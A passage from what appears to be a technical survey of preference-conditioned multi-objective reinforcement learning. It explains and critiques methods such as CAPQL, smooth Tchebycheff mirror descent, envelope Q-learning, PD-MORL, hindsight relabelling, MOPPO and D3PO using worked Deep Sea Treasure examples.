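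A simplified version of the submarine problem shows the effect. If the submarine can randomise only in its starting cell, between the routes to the two end treasures, the best probability of choosing the farthest is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(141w − 18)/α))

With α = 0, this jumps from 0 to 1 at w = 18/141. With α = 1, it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as w goes from 0.112 to 0.143, and with α = 0.1, the same rise spans only 0.003 in w. A user who wants fine control therefore needs a large bonus.

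But the bonus applies in every cell. A completely random choice among four moves has an entropy of about 1.39, so with α = 1 an extra random step can add 1.39 to the reward, while the time penalty subtracts less than 1. The submarine is then rewarded for wandering in open water, and its return without the bonus falls well below the front. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and observed it on a simulated hopping robot. Raising α made training faster and steadier at first, but at 0.8, the largest value they tried, final performance dropped. They also tested only weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting, so we can learn little from their results about the ends of the front.

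### The smooth Tchebycheff method

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, aim for one continuous answer per weight vector without the bias. They use a smooth form of the Tchebycheff score from *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024), a paper on optimisation without randomness or constraints:

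u(G, w) = −τ log Σₖ exp(wₖ(Iₖ − Gₖ)/τ)

As the smoothing parameter τ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary Tchebycheff score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. For any positive τ, every objective affects the score, which breaks the ties. In the example above, with τ = 1, the direct route to the treasure worth 50 scores −13.62 and the route with two wasted steps scores −14.02.

For randomised submarine policies, the score picks a definite mixture of the two end treasures. These are the exact solutions for τ = 1 and the utopia point (125, 0):

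| Weight on treasure | Best by weighted sum | Chance of the farthest treasure by smooth Tchebycheff | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | nearest | 18% | (23.4, −4.3) |
| 0.1 | nearest | 39% | (49.4, −8.1) |
| 0.2 | farthest | 63% | (78.4, −12.3) |
| 0.5 | farthest | 90% | (111.7, −17.2) |

Kubo and colleagues prove three results for finite discounted problems in which a run can start in any state and all weights are positive.

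- Each weight vector has exactly one best return vector, and it is Pareto-optimal. Maximising u is the same as minimising Σₖ exp(wₖ(Iₖ − Gₖ)/τ), which is strictly convex in G. A strictly convex function has only one minimum on a polytope.
- Every point on the front is best for some weight vector, so nothing is out of reach.
- The best return vector is Lipschitz continuous in the weights, as long as every weight is at least some δ > 0. This means that a change in the weights moves the return vector by at most a constant times the size of that change.

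Together these results justify sweeping through the weights to cover the front. The constant in the last result is U/μ, where U grows like exp(β/τ) and β is the largest possible shortfall on any objective. For the submarine, a run without treasure falls short by 125, so with τ = 1 the constant exceeds 10⁵⁴. The mixtures in the table change fairly gradually, so the bound is very loose. It rules out jumps but doesn't help decide how finely to space the weights.

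Continuity also depends on randomisation. A deterministic submarine has only ten Pareto-optimal returns, so its return jumps whenever a change of weights moves it from one to another. The smooth score can still pick out points on a front that curves inward, but users who need each run to be predictable do not get the continuity guarantee.

### The mirror-descent update

The score u has no Bellman equation either. Kubo and colleagues get around this by solving a series of ordinary single-reward problems. For a fixed weight vector, each iteration k works as follows:

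1. Compute the return vector G(πₖ) of the current policy.
2. Compute the gradient gₖ of u at that point. Each component is wᵢ multiplied by a factor that grows with objective i's weighted shortfall, so the objective that lags most gets extra weight.
3. Combine the rewards into one, rₖ(s, a) = gₖ · r(s, a).
4. Find the policy that maximises the return from rₖ minus a penalty for departing from πₖ.

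The penalty is L times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. With it, the last step has an explicit solution:

πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) exp(Qₖ₊₁(s, a)/κ), with κ = L(1 − γ)

Q is the value of an action in the penalised problem. The update is mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that measures distance in a way suited to probabilities. If the submarine goes mostly to the nearest treasure, its treasure shortfall is large, so the weight on treasure rises and the next policy moves somewhat towards the farthest treasure. The penalty stops the policy from jumping all the way to that corner.

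CAPQL is the case where the score is linear and the penalty is always measured against the uniformly random policy, so the pull towards randomness persists throughout training. Here the penalty is measured against the previous policy, so it fades as the policies converge and leaves no bias in the final result.

After k iterations, the score is within LD/k of the best possible, where D is the divergence between the starting policy and an optimal one. The proof holds with L = w²ₘₐₓR²/(4τ(1 − γ)⁴), where wₘₐₓ is the largest weight and R bounds the size of the reward vector. The factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 625 at γ = 0.8 but 100 million at γ = 0.99, so guaranteed progress is extremely slow for long tasks.

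Kubo and colleagues tested the method on a problem with four states, two actions and γ = 0.8, where they could compute everything exactly. Across 100 weight vectors, weighted sums found only the corners of the front. CAPQL found points in between but became less accurate as it spread them out. The new method's points lay on the front and covered it more evenly at all three values of τ, as the theory predicts for this setting.

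### From tables to neural networks

The proofs assume that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. The deep version instead trains one policy network and one critic, a network that estimates the return vector. Both take the preference weights as input. This version departs from the theory in several ways.

The utopia point is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it from the 99th percentile of recent rewards. Multiplying the estimate by factors from 0.1 to 5 did not consistently hurt performance on eight tasks.

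A bigger change is that the deep version computes the gradient separately in each state, from the critic's estimate of the return still to come, while the theory computes it once per iteration, from the average return of the whole run. For a submarine halfway to the farthest treasure, the critic's estimate leaves out the steps already taken, so the balance between treasure and time can shift during a run, which the proofs don't cover.

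The penalty relative to the previous policy is also hard to keep stable with continuous actions, so Kubo and colleagues tested only a simpler variant, PCSAC, on the robot tasks. PCSAC uses a standard entropy bonus, which brings back some of CAPQL's bias. The version with the full penalty had the best average hypervolume rank on eight tasks with discrete actions, but this is evidence of performance, not of uniqueness or continuity. Kubo and colleagues note that neural networks may introduce new failures and leave analyzing them to future work.

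Other theoretical work is moving in this direction. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine a weighted Tchebycheff score with an actor-critic method and seek guarantees on the number of samples it needs. They target Pareto stationarity, which is weaker than Pareto optimality. No small change to the parameters of a Pareto-stationary policy improves every objective at once, but a distant policy might. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the theory of concave scores of the occupancy measure, which include Kubo and colleagues' score, from tables to linear models. Its guarantees require the score to have a particular structure and do not cover deep networks, which are not linear models.

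## Envelope Q-learning and reusing experience across preferences

A network that takes preference weights as input has to learn a policy for every weighting from the same experience. A run under one weighting is often useful for another. For example, if the submarine finds the farthest treasure while ignoring time, that route is also the best one for a user who weights treasure and time equally. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) proposed envelope Q-learning, which passes such discoveries from one weighting to another. It has become the standard baseline for single-network methods.

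The method uses weighted sums, so on the original Deep Sea Treasure map it can learn only the two supported treasures. Yang and colleagues tested it on a convex version of the map, where all ten are supported.

### The envelope backup

Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate of each action's return with a backup, which sets the estimate to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

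Envelope Q-learning estimates a whole return vector, Q(s, a, w), for each state s, action a and weight vector w. One neural network takes the state and the weights as input and outputs a vector for every action. For the submarine's four moves and two objectives, that makes eight numbers. The backup is

(TQ)(s, a, w) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a\*, w\*)], where (a\*, w\*) maximises w · Q(s′, a′, w′) over all a′ and w′

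Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the possible next states. Every candidate is scored with the current weights w. The alternative weights w′ only add candidates, because the network's return vector for w′ may score higher than its vector for w. The backup keeps the full highest-scoring vector so that later backups can score it with other weights.

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains a similar network with a plain backup, which sets w′ = w and so searches only over actions.

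### A two-action example

Suppose the submarine moves right from the start, which earns (0, −1), and there is no discounting. In the next cell, moving down leads to the treasure worth 2, and continuing right leads to the farthest one. The network has learned the long route under the weights (0.9, 0.1) but still has a poor estimate of it under equal weights. The backup is for equal weights, so both score columns use them:

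| Next action | Estimate under (0.5, 0.5) | Score | Estimate under (0.9, 0.1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | (2, −2) | 0 | (2, −2) | 0 |
| Right | (4, −18) | −7 | (124, −18) | 53 |

The plain backup uses only the estimates under equal weights. It selects "down" and sets the target to (2, −3), which scores −0.5. The envelope backup also uses the estimates under (0.9, 0.1), so it selects "right" and sets the target to (124, −19), which scores 52.5 and is the correct answer. The plain backup would find this answer only after more updates had improved the estimate under equal weights.

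A wider search can also spread errors from one preference to another. If the estimate under (0.9, 0.1) were far too high, the envelope backup would copy the error into the estimate for equal weights. To reduce overestimates, Yang and colleagues use double Q-learning, a standard technique in which one copy of the network chooses an action and another estimates its value.

### In what sense the backup converges

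An update is a contraction if it always brings two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating it then leads to the same answer from any starting point. Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two estimates by their largest difference in weighted score:

d(Q, Q′) = sup |w · (Q(s, a, w) − Q′(s, a, w))| over all s, a and w

This is a pseudo-metric, meaning two different estimates can be at distance zero. With equal weights, for example, (10, 0) and (0, 10) count as the same.

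Yang and colleagues state that each backup shrinks this distance by at least the factor γ, but their proof has a gap. Its last step needs a bound on vectors that the network predicts for w′ and the backup scores with w. The distance only compares vectors scored with their own weights. Suppose two networks agree everywhere except at the weights (0, 1), where one predicts (100, −5) for some action and the other predicts (0, −5). Their distance is zero because these weights give treasure no weight. A backup for the weights (1, 0) can use the 100 from the first network but not from the second, so the distance grows.

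The convergence result survives in a narrower form. Let U(s, a, w) be the highest score, under w, of any vector that the network holds for that state and action. The envelope backup changes it to

U(s, a, w) ← w · r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of U(s′, a′, w)]

For fixed weights, this is the ordinary backup for a single reward, which is a contraction with factor γ. After the first envelope backup, U also equals the score under w of the vector stored for w. The scores therefore converge to the optimum for every weighting. The vectors need not converge to a unique answer. At w = 18/141, for example, the nearest and farthest treasures tie, so either vector is correct.

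This argument assumes a table with exact backups over all weights. A neural network only approximates the table, and the algorithm searches a random sample of weights because it cannot search them all.

### The two-part loss

The network learns by reducing the gap between its prediction and the target y from the backup. Yang and colleagues combine two measures of that gap:

L_A = E[‖y − Q(s, a, w)‖²]

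L_B = E[|w · y − w · Q(s, a, w)|]

L = (1 − λ)L_A + λL_B

L_A compares whole vectors, and L_B compares only their weighted scores. During training λ rises slowly from 0 to 1, so the loss shifts from L_A to L_B. This is a form of homotopy optimisation, which solves a series of gradually changing problems, starting each from the previous solution.

L_A pulls the predictions towards real return vectors, but it has many local minima because the best vector jumps as the weights change. L_B avoids these jumps because two policies have equal scores at the weights where one overtakes the other.

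Used alone, however, L_B has too many solutions. If the weights are equal and the target is (124, −19), any vector whose entries add up to 105 has zero loss, including (1000, −895). Yang and colleagues describe the loss surface as too flat to optimise. A wrong vector would also distort the targets for other weightings, because the envelope search could select it. Under the weights (0.9, 0.1), the true vector scores 109.7 and the false one scores 810.5. Starting with L_A brings the predictions near real returns before L_B takes over, but L_B itself does not keep them there.

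### Relabelling stored transitions

The preference weights affect the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. If the submarine moves right from the start, it enters the same cell and receives (0, −1) whatever the weights are. A record of that step is therefore valid training data for any weights. Relabelling means training on each stored transition under weights other than the ones that produced it.

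The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 technique for agents that pursue goals. If a robot misses its goal, the technique also trains on the run as if the place the robot reached had been the goal. Yang and colleagues instead draw new weights at random. Their training loop works as follows:

1. Draw weights w for the run. At each step, take the action with the highest w · Q(s, a, w), or occasionally a random action.
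2. Store each transition as (s, a, r, s′), without the weights.
3. Draw a batch of stored transitions and a separate batch of weight vectors, and pair every transition with every weight vector.
4. Compute the target for each pair, using the batch of weight vectors as the alternatives in the envelope search.
5. Update the network with the combined loss and raise λ slightly.

Pairing each of 32 transitions with each of 16 weight vectors gives 512 training examples per update. On a tree-shaped problem with up to 128 best solutions, Yang and colleagues found that drawing more weight vectors per update helped both the envelope and the plain version. The envelope version needed fewer weight vectors to reach the same error.

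Relabelling adds no new states, though. If no run has gone near the farthest treasure, the agent cannot discover it by training on old steps with weights that favour treasure.

After training, the network can immediately act on weights supplied by a user. If the user cannot supply weights but can score the results, Yang and colleagues keep the network fixed and search for the weights that earn the highest scores. On the tree problem with six objectives, 15 runs were enough to put at least 0.75 of the weight on the one objective that counted. On the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, 100 runs gave the right objective the largest weight in only three of the five variants.

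### PD-MORL's cosine term and key preferences

Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022), in *PD-MORL*, drop the search over alternative weights and change how the backup chooses the next action. It takes the action a′ with the largest

cos(w_p, Q(s′, a′, w)) × (w · Q(s′, a′, w))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the simplest version, w_p equals w.

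In the PD-MORL paper's example, energy efficiency runs from 0 to 1, a latency reward runs from 1 to 10, and the weights are (0.9, 0.1). One action returns (0.9, 1) and the other (0.1, 10). The weighted sums are 0.91 and 1.09, so an ordinary backup chooses the second action, although the user cares mostly about efficiency. PD-MORL multiplies each sum by the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and that action's return vector. The cosines are 0.75 and 0.12, so the products are 0.68 and 0.13, and PD-MORL chooses the first action.

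This changes what the weights mean, because PD-MORL treats them partly as a direction in which the return vector should point. The second action is better by the weighted sum, and a designer could have dealt with the mismatch by rescaling the rewards instead. The change also undermines the convergence proof of Basaklar and colleagues, which assumes that the chosen action has the highest weighted sum, an assumption their own example violates.

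Negative returns can also make the rule choose the wrong treasure. With the weights (0.05, 0.95), the submarine's weighted sum is −0.9 for the nearest treasure and −11.85 for the farthest. Both cosines are also negative, so the products are positive, at 0.60 for the nearest and 1.18 for the farthest. The rule would therefore send the submarine to the farthest treasure, even though the nearest has the higher weighted sum.

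PD-MORL's key preferences prevent this error. Before the main training, separate runs find a solution for each objective alone and one for equal weights. Scaling each solution's return vector to length 1 gives the direction of returns under those weights. Interpolating between these directions gives a direction w_p for any other weights. On the submarine problem, (0.05, 0.95) becomes roughly (0.74, −0.65). The products are −0.90 for the nearest treasure and −9.96 for the farthest, so the nearest scores higher.

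The method therefore depends on good early solutions. On a simulated hopping robot, the agent trained only for the first objective earned returns of (1778, 4971), and the agent trained only for the second earned (3533, 3165). Each agent outscored the other on the objective it wasn't trained for. This was the only one of five robot tasks where PD-MORL had a lower hypervolume than a stored collection of policies.

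PD-MORL also stores every transition again with several random weight vectors. Basaklar and colleagues note that a robot told to save energy falls less often, so its runs last longer and fill the memory with data from energy-saving weights. Random relabelling reduces this imbalance. Ten parallel processes, each with its own range of weights, spread the new runs across trade-offs.

### Q-Pensieve's stored Q-networks

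An estimate that was good early in training can get worse later, as the network adjusts to other weightings. Hung, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Pensieve*, guard against this by keeping copies of the Q-network from earlier in training. For weights w, the new policy aims for

π(a | s, w) ∝ exp( (1/α) max over w′ and Q′ of w · Q′(s, a, w′) )

where Q′ ranges over the stored copies and α sets how random the policy is. Envelope Q-learning searches over weights in the current network, while Q-Pensieve also searches over past networks. It does so when it updates the policy rather than in the backup, which suits robots with continuous actions. The usual settings are four copies and five weight vectors, so each action has 20 candidate vectors.

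Hung and colleagues varied the number of copies on a four-legged robot, with five training runs per setting. Four copies raised the average weighted return from 817 to 1,404, but hypervolume rose only from 9.3 to 10.0 million, well within the spread between runs. With six copies, the return was 1,531 and hypervolume was 12.7 million. In another test, they trained ordinary single-preference agents for 100,000 steps and then gave them the stored networks of a Q-Pensieve agent. The agents then escaped the poor policies they had been stuck on.

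However, an old network may score higher either because it preserves a good behaviour that the current one has lost or because it overestimates the value. Hung and colleagues prove convergence for finite tables, where the estimates are exact, so overestimates cannot arise.

### Hindsight preference replay

CAPQL, the entropy-based method of Lu and colleagues, trains on each transition only under the weights that produced it. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, add relabelled copies to its memory and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They choose the new weights in two ways:

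- Neighbourhood sampling draws weights close to the original ones. Around equal weights, the settings they explored give a standard deviation of between 0.07 and 0.15.
- Return-aligned relabelling gives each objective a weight that grows with its return over the whole run, so the new weights reflect what the run achieved.

The original transitions stay in the memory, and relabelled ones make up 30% to 70% of each training batch. Shianifar and colleagues compared CAPQL with and without relabelled transitions on six simulated robots, with 300,000 steps and five training runs each. Relabelling raised hypervolume on five robots and expected utility, the average weighted return over many preference weights, on four. Hypervolume rose most on the humanoid, from 0.52 million to 9.63 million, but fell from 8.7 million to 6.0 million on the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot.

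### Preference coverage collapse

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested relabelling with achieved trade-offs on a larger scale. They ran four algorithms on nine robot and control tasks, usually with 16 training runs of 150,000 steps for each algorithm-task pair. Relabelling harmed performance in 19 of the 36 pairs, improved it in one and had no clear effect in 16. The effects, measured as Cohen's d (the difference in average expected utility divided by the typical spread between runs), ranged from −4.03 to +1.03.

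These figures already exclude the effect of a flaw in the usual relabelling formula, which sets negative achieved values to zero. Energy costs are always negative, so energy always gets a relabelled weight of zero. Rescaling each objective to its observed range changed the effect on one four-legged robot from −1.41 to +0.04. The return-aligned formula of Shianifar and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it gives almost no weight to an objective with a large negative return.

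Bonin and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to a narrow range of preference weights in the training data. When a hopping robot falls after a few steps, it has still achieved some arbitrary trade-off, and relabelling assigns the matching weights to the whole run. Each transition is still valid data, but after many such runs the network hardly trains on any other weights. In the harmed combinations, the policy's utility was more than 10% below the unmodified algorithm's on an average of 69% of all preference weights.

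The best evidence for this explanation comes from varying the share of transitions that receive new weights. For CAPQL on the hopping robot, the effect was +0.15 at 25%, +0.02 at 50%, −0.49 at 75% and −3.48 at 100%. Keeping the original weights on a quarter of the transitions therefore prevented most of the damage. Noisy training targets are a less likely cause, because the prediction error was smaller on relabelled transitions in 34 of the 36 combinations.

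The remedy is to move the weights only part of the way:

w_used = 0.75 w_requested + 0.25 w_achieved

If the user asked for (0.5, 0.5) and the run achieved (0.9, 0.1), training uses (0.6, 0.4). This repaired 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and raised the one positive effect from +1.03 to +2.42, but it made one previously unaffected combination worse.

Random relabelling, as in envelope Q-learning and PD-MORL, does not narrow the weights in this way. Bonin and colleagues tried it with CAPQL on two robots and found effects of −0.15 and +0.12, too uncertain to show whether it helped or hurt.

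### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies ran CAPQL on the same six robots. Converting the expected utilities of Shianifar and colleagues to Cohen's d puts the results on one scale:

| Robot | Added copies, Shianifar and colleagues | Achieved weights, Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | +1.2 | −3.48 |
| Walker | +1.1 | −2.16 |
| Half-cheetah | −0.1 | −0.63 |
| Humanoid | +3.8 | +0.12 |
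| Ant | +1.4 | +0.04 |
| Swimmer | −0.1 | −0.48 |

Differences in relabelling explain the difference in harm. Shianifar and colleagues keep the original weights in at least 30% of each batch and draw many of the new weights from near the originals. Bonin and colleagues also describe their relabelled copies as additions, but their main result for the hopper equals their result for replacing every label, so their main experiments evidently replaced them all. Severe damage appeared only when all or nearly all labels were replaced.

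Bonin and colleagues found almost no gain on the hopper when they replaced a quarter or half of the labels, but Shianifar and colleagues found a large one. Neighbourhood sampling may explain some of the difference, and the longer training may too, since the humanoid's gains came late. The difference could also be due to chance, because each version had only five runs and the hopper's hypervolume gain had a p-value of 0.07.

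## Policy-gradient training with preference weights as input

Q-learning can reuse stored transitions under new preference weights, but policy-gradient methods learn only from runs of the current policy, so each run has to use the preference weights that the update will train the policy for. Policy-gradient methods therefore need more fresh experience, but they can be steadier. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) reports that envelope Q-learning reached good results in some runs and then lost them later in training, probably through forgetting. The paper's own policy-gradient method did not have this problem.

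### Multi-objective PPO

The method, MOPPO, extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. It trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates returns. Both take the state and the preference weights w as input. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw w uniformly from all possible weightings and run the policy with it, keeping w fixed during the run.
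2. For each action taken, compute a separate advantage Aᵢ for each objective, which is the return that followed minus the critic's estimate. The critic has one output per objective.
3. Combine the advantages into one number, A = Σ wᵢAᵢ/σᵢ, where σᵢ is a running estimate of the spread of objective i's returns.
4. Make actions with a positive A more probable and the others less probable, and train the critic to predict the observed returns.

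The critic's outputs are unweighted, but it still needs w as input because the policy's future behaviour depends on w. In the submarine's starting cell, for example, the expected treasure is 1 if the weights favour speed and 124 if they favour treasure.

Training without the weights as input produces a single policy that does best on average over all weightings. De las Heras Molins and colleagues use this policy as a baseline when testing whether MOPPO's behavior matches the weights it is given.

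Dividing by σᵢ stops an objective with large numbers from dominating, but it also changes what the weights mean. Suppose half the submarine's runs reach the nearest treasure and half the farthest. The returns from the start then have standard deviations of 61.5 for treasure and 9 for time. Dividing by these values makes the two treasures tie at a treasure weight of 0.5 instead of 0.128.

### Clipping

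PPO makes several updates from the same batch of runs, so the policy gradually moves away from the one that collected the data. To limit this drift, PPO tracks the ratio

ρ = π(a | s, w) / π_old(a | s, w)

where π_old is the policy that collected the batch. It then maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A )

The clip function limits ρ to a window, usually from 0.8 to 1.2. If the old policy chose a good action with probability 0.5, raising that probability beyond 0.6 doesn't increase the objective any further, so the gradient for that action becomes zero. If the action was bad and its probability has risen above 0.6, the gradient still pushes it down. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only when ρ has left the window in the direction that improves the objective.

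### Architecture

Terekhov and Gulcehre compared three ways of feeding in the weights:

- A multi-body network processes the state through a separate first layer for each objective and averages the results using the weights.
- A merge network encodes the state and the weights separately and multiplies the two encodings element by element.
- A hypernetwork takes the weights and outputs the parameters of the last layer.

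They also tested whether the actor and critic should share their early layers, known as the trunk. The table gives hypervolumes over five runs on Minecart, where a cart collects two ores and burns fuel, and on Reacher, where a robot arm has four targets:

| Network | Minecart | Reacher (×10⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-body, shared trunk | 132.7 ± 11.3 | 2.64 ± 0.87 |
| Multi-body, separate trunks | 115.8 ± 15.5 | 3.21 ± 0.64 |
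| Hypernetwork, shared trunk | 97.9 ± 16.5 | 2.45 ± 0.91 |
| Merge network, shared trunk | 84.2 ± 14.1 | 3.33 ± 0.17 |

The merge network had the lowest score on Minecart and the highest on Reacher, so these results don't support a general ranking. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses the merge design in a version of MOPPO for trucks.

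The amount of randomness in the policy mattered at least as much. PPO usually adds an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient, and on Minecart all 12 configurations failed when that coefficient was 0.001. Terekhov and Gulcehre instead set a target entropy that falls during training and adjust the coefficient to keep the policy's entropy near the target. All three schedules they tried for the target worked about equally well.

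On the convex map of Deep Sea Treasure, all the variants covered the Pareto front after about 100,000 steps. Some produced a few poor policies when the weight on time was close to zero. Detours barely reduce the weighted return under such weights, so training does little to discourage them.

### Opposed advantages and D3PO

MOPPO computes a weighted sum of the objectives' advantages before clipping. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) argue that weighting this early destroys information. In their example, the weights are equal and an action has an advantage of +1 on one objective and −0.9 on the other. The two strong signals nearly cancel, leaving a weighted sum of 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05.

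Their algorithm, D3PO, clips each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards:

Lᵢ = E[ min( ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) ]

actor loss = −Σ wᵢLᵢ + λ × (diversity term)

In support of the argument, Ambadkar and colleagues found that the gradients of different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps, and that early summing cancelled about 60% to 65% of the total size of the advantages.

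Two unrelated gradients would oppose each other about half the time, so conflict in 36% to 53% of cases is no more than chance would produce. Chance would also produce some cancellation. If advantages are independent, normally distributed and equally weighted, summing them cancels 29% of their total size with two objectives and 59% with six. One of the problems with heavy cancellation, a fruit-picking task, has six objectives.

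Weighted advantages should sometimes cancel. Suppose the submarine chooses between the nearest and farthest treasures with equal probability. Heading for the farthest one then has an advantage of +61.5 on treasure and −9 on time. At a treasure weight of 18/141, the weighted advantages cancel exactly, which is correct because a user with those weights has no reason to prefer either treasure.

### Whether late weighting keeps more signal

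Ambadkar and colleagues prove that early and late weighting give identical gradients while ρ is inside the clipping window. Clipping has no effect there, so both methods sum the same weighted advantages, and advantages with opposite signs cancel just as much under late weighting as under early weighting. At the first update on each batch, every ratio ρ is 1, so the two methods cannot differ.

They differ only when the ratio has left the window and the objectives disagree about the action. The table gives the push on ρ in the example above, with a window from 0.8 to 1.2:

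| Ratio ρ | Early weighting | Late weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −0.45 |

When the ratio is above 1.2, early weighting produces no gradient. Late weighting clips the positive advantage but keeps the negative one, so it pushes the ratio down. Ambadkar and colleagues describe this as preserving a valid learning signal that early weighting discards. But the user's weights slightly favour this action, and late weighting makes it less probable until the ratio falls to 1.2, where the two advantages nearly cancel again.

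The difference has a simple exact form. Let P be the sum of the weighted positive advantages and N the size of the sum of the weighted negative ones. For each action,

late objective = early objective − min(P, N) × (distance of ρ from the window)

This follows from writing out the clipped terms on each side of the clipping window, and it holds for any number of objectives. Late weighting is therefore early weighting plus a penalty for leaving the window, and the penalty is larger where the objectives conflict more. Late weighting could well make training more stable because the penalty restrains the policy, but it does not recover the 60% to 65% of advantage that cancels in the sum.

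This reading suggests comparing D3PO with early weighting under a tighter clipping window (a smaller ε) or an explicit penalty on large policy changes. Ambadkar and colleagues state that no choice of ε would fix early weighting, but all their experiments use ε = 0.2.

### The diversity term

The second part of D3PO is meant to prevent collapse, in which the network acts in nearly the same way whatever the weights. For each w, the algorithm adds a little random noise to get nearby weights w′ and computes

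E[ ( KL(π(· | s, w) ‖ π(· | s, w′)) − α‖w − w′‖₁ )² ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of action probabilities, and ‖w − w′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. The term is smallest when the difference in behaviour is proportional to the difference in weights.

With α = 1, for example, moving the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45) should produce a divergence of 0.1. If the submarine moves right from the start with probability 50% under the first weights, a probability of either 71% or 29% under the second meets the target. The term requires behaviour to change, but the rewards have to determine the direction.

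The diversity term can also encourage changes that no user wants. On the original treasure map, the farthest treasure is best for every treasure weight above 0.128, so a policy that maximises the weighted sum should not change between weights of 0.5 and 0.55. Ambadkar and colleagues expect the rewards to outweigh the diversity term in such cases.

### Ablations

Ambadkar and colleagues removed parts of D3PO on three simulated robots, with 1.5 million steps and five runs for each version. The hypervolumes are in units of 100,000:

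| Version | Humanoid | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early weighting, with diversity term | 1.50 (one point) | 1.23 | 1.53 |
| Normalised advantages, then early weighting | 2.67 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| Late weighting, no diversity term | 2.32 (one point) | 1.22 | 1.86 |
| Full D3PO | 3.76 | 1.30 | 1.91 |

On the humanoid, the front shrank to a single point unless training used both late weighting and the diversity term. On the hopper, all four versions scored about the same.

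The version in the second row scales each objective's advantages separately but still adds them up before clipping. It did not collapse on the humanoid, which complicates the case for late weighting. The figures from Ambadkar and colleagues show nearly equal gains on the humanoid, 1.17 from normalisation and 1.09 from late weighting, although they write that separate clipping contributed much more than normalisation, particularly there. The gain from late weighting was clearly larger only on the ant, at 0.31 against 0.07 from normalisation.

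The paper also describes the normalised version inconsistently. The formula scales the advantages before weighting them, but a later proof applies the weights first. Scaling after weighting would undo much of the weighting, because dividing by the spread of a batch removes any factor common to the batch. If the experiment used that order, its results understate how effective early weighting can be.

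The humanoid hypervolume stayed between 3.72 and 3.76 for any diversity-term strength λ from 0.01 to 1. The choice of α mattered more. At α = 0 the term rewards identical behaviour under different weights, and the front again collapsed to one point. At α = 10 the hypervolume fell to 3.20.

Early weighting does not always cause collapse. In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with PPO and combined the objectives before clipping. Of 100 weightings sampled in simulation, 67 gave behaviours that none of the others dominated. The same network then ran on a real robot without further training. Changing only the weights cut energy use by up to 30% compared with balanced weights.

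In this system, only the rewards for command tracking, stability and efficiency had adjustable weights. Rewards for posture and foot contact, which any usable gait needs, had a fixed weight. Alternative designs raised the robot's fall rate from 6% of runs to as much as 21.8%. Choosing objectives carefully may therefore prevent some of the conflict that D3PO is designed to manage during optimisation.

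### Hypernetworks that output a whole policy

In the methods above, every trade-off shares most of the same parameters. A hypernetwork can instead produce a complete set of policy parameters for each weight vector. Hyper-MORL, the method of Shu and colleagues, uses

θ(w) = M f(w) + b

where θ(w) is the list of all the policy's parameters, f is a small network that turns the weights into ten numbers, M is a matrix and b is a list as long as θ. Each policy is thus a shared policy b plus a mixture of ten learned directions. For a policy with 11,150 parameters, M and b together hold about 123,000 numbers, as many as eleven stored policies.

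Training starts with M at zero, so every weight vector gives the same policy. For the first 15% of the training budget, training improves b under equal weights. After that, each update draws several weight vectors, runs the policy for each, and computes how the policy's parameters should change to raise the weighted return. The chain rule converts these changes into changes to M, f and b. The initial equal-we`phase` raised hypervolume by more than 40% on two of the seven robot problems and changed it by less than 10% on the others.

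Ten directions may be more than necessary. On the ant, even one direction gave a higher hypervolume than an evolutionary algorithm that stores separate policies.

Hypernetworks can be hard to train. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, mix the output of theirs with an ordinary set of policy parameters θ₁ that all weightings share:

θ(w) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αφ(w)

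Here φ is the hypernetwork and α sets its share of the policy's parameters. PSL-MORL uses Q-learning or a related actor-critic method instead of PPO. When the hypernetwork supplied all the parameters, hypervolume on the ant task fell from 8.63 million to 1.39 million. Simply adding the two sets of parameters gave a hypervolume of 4.27 million.

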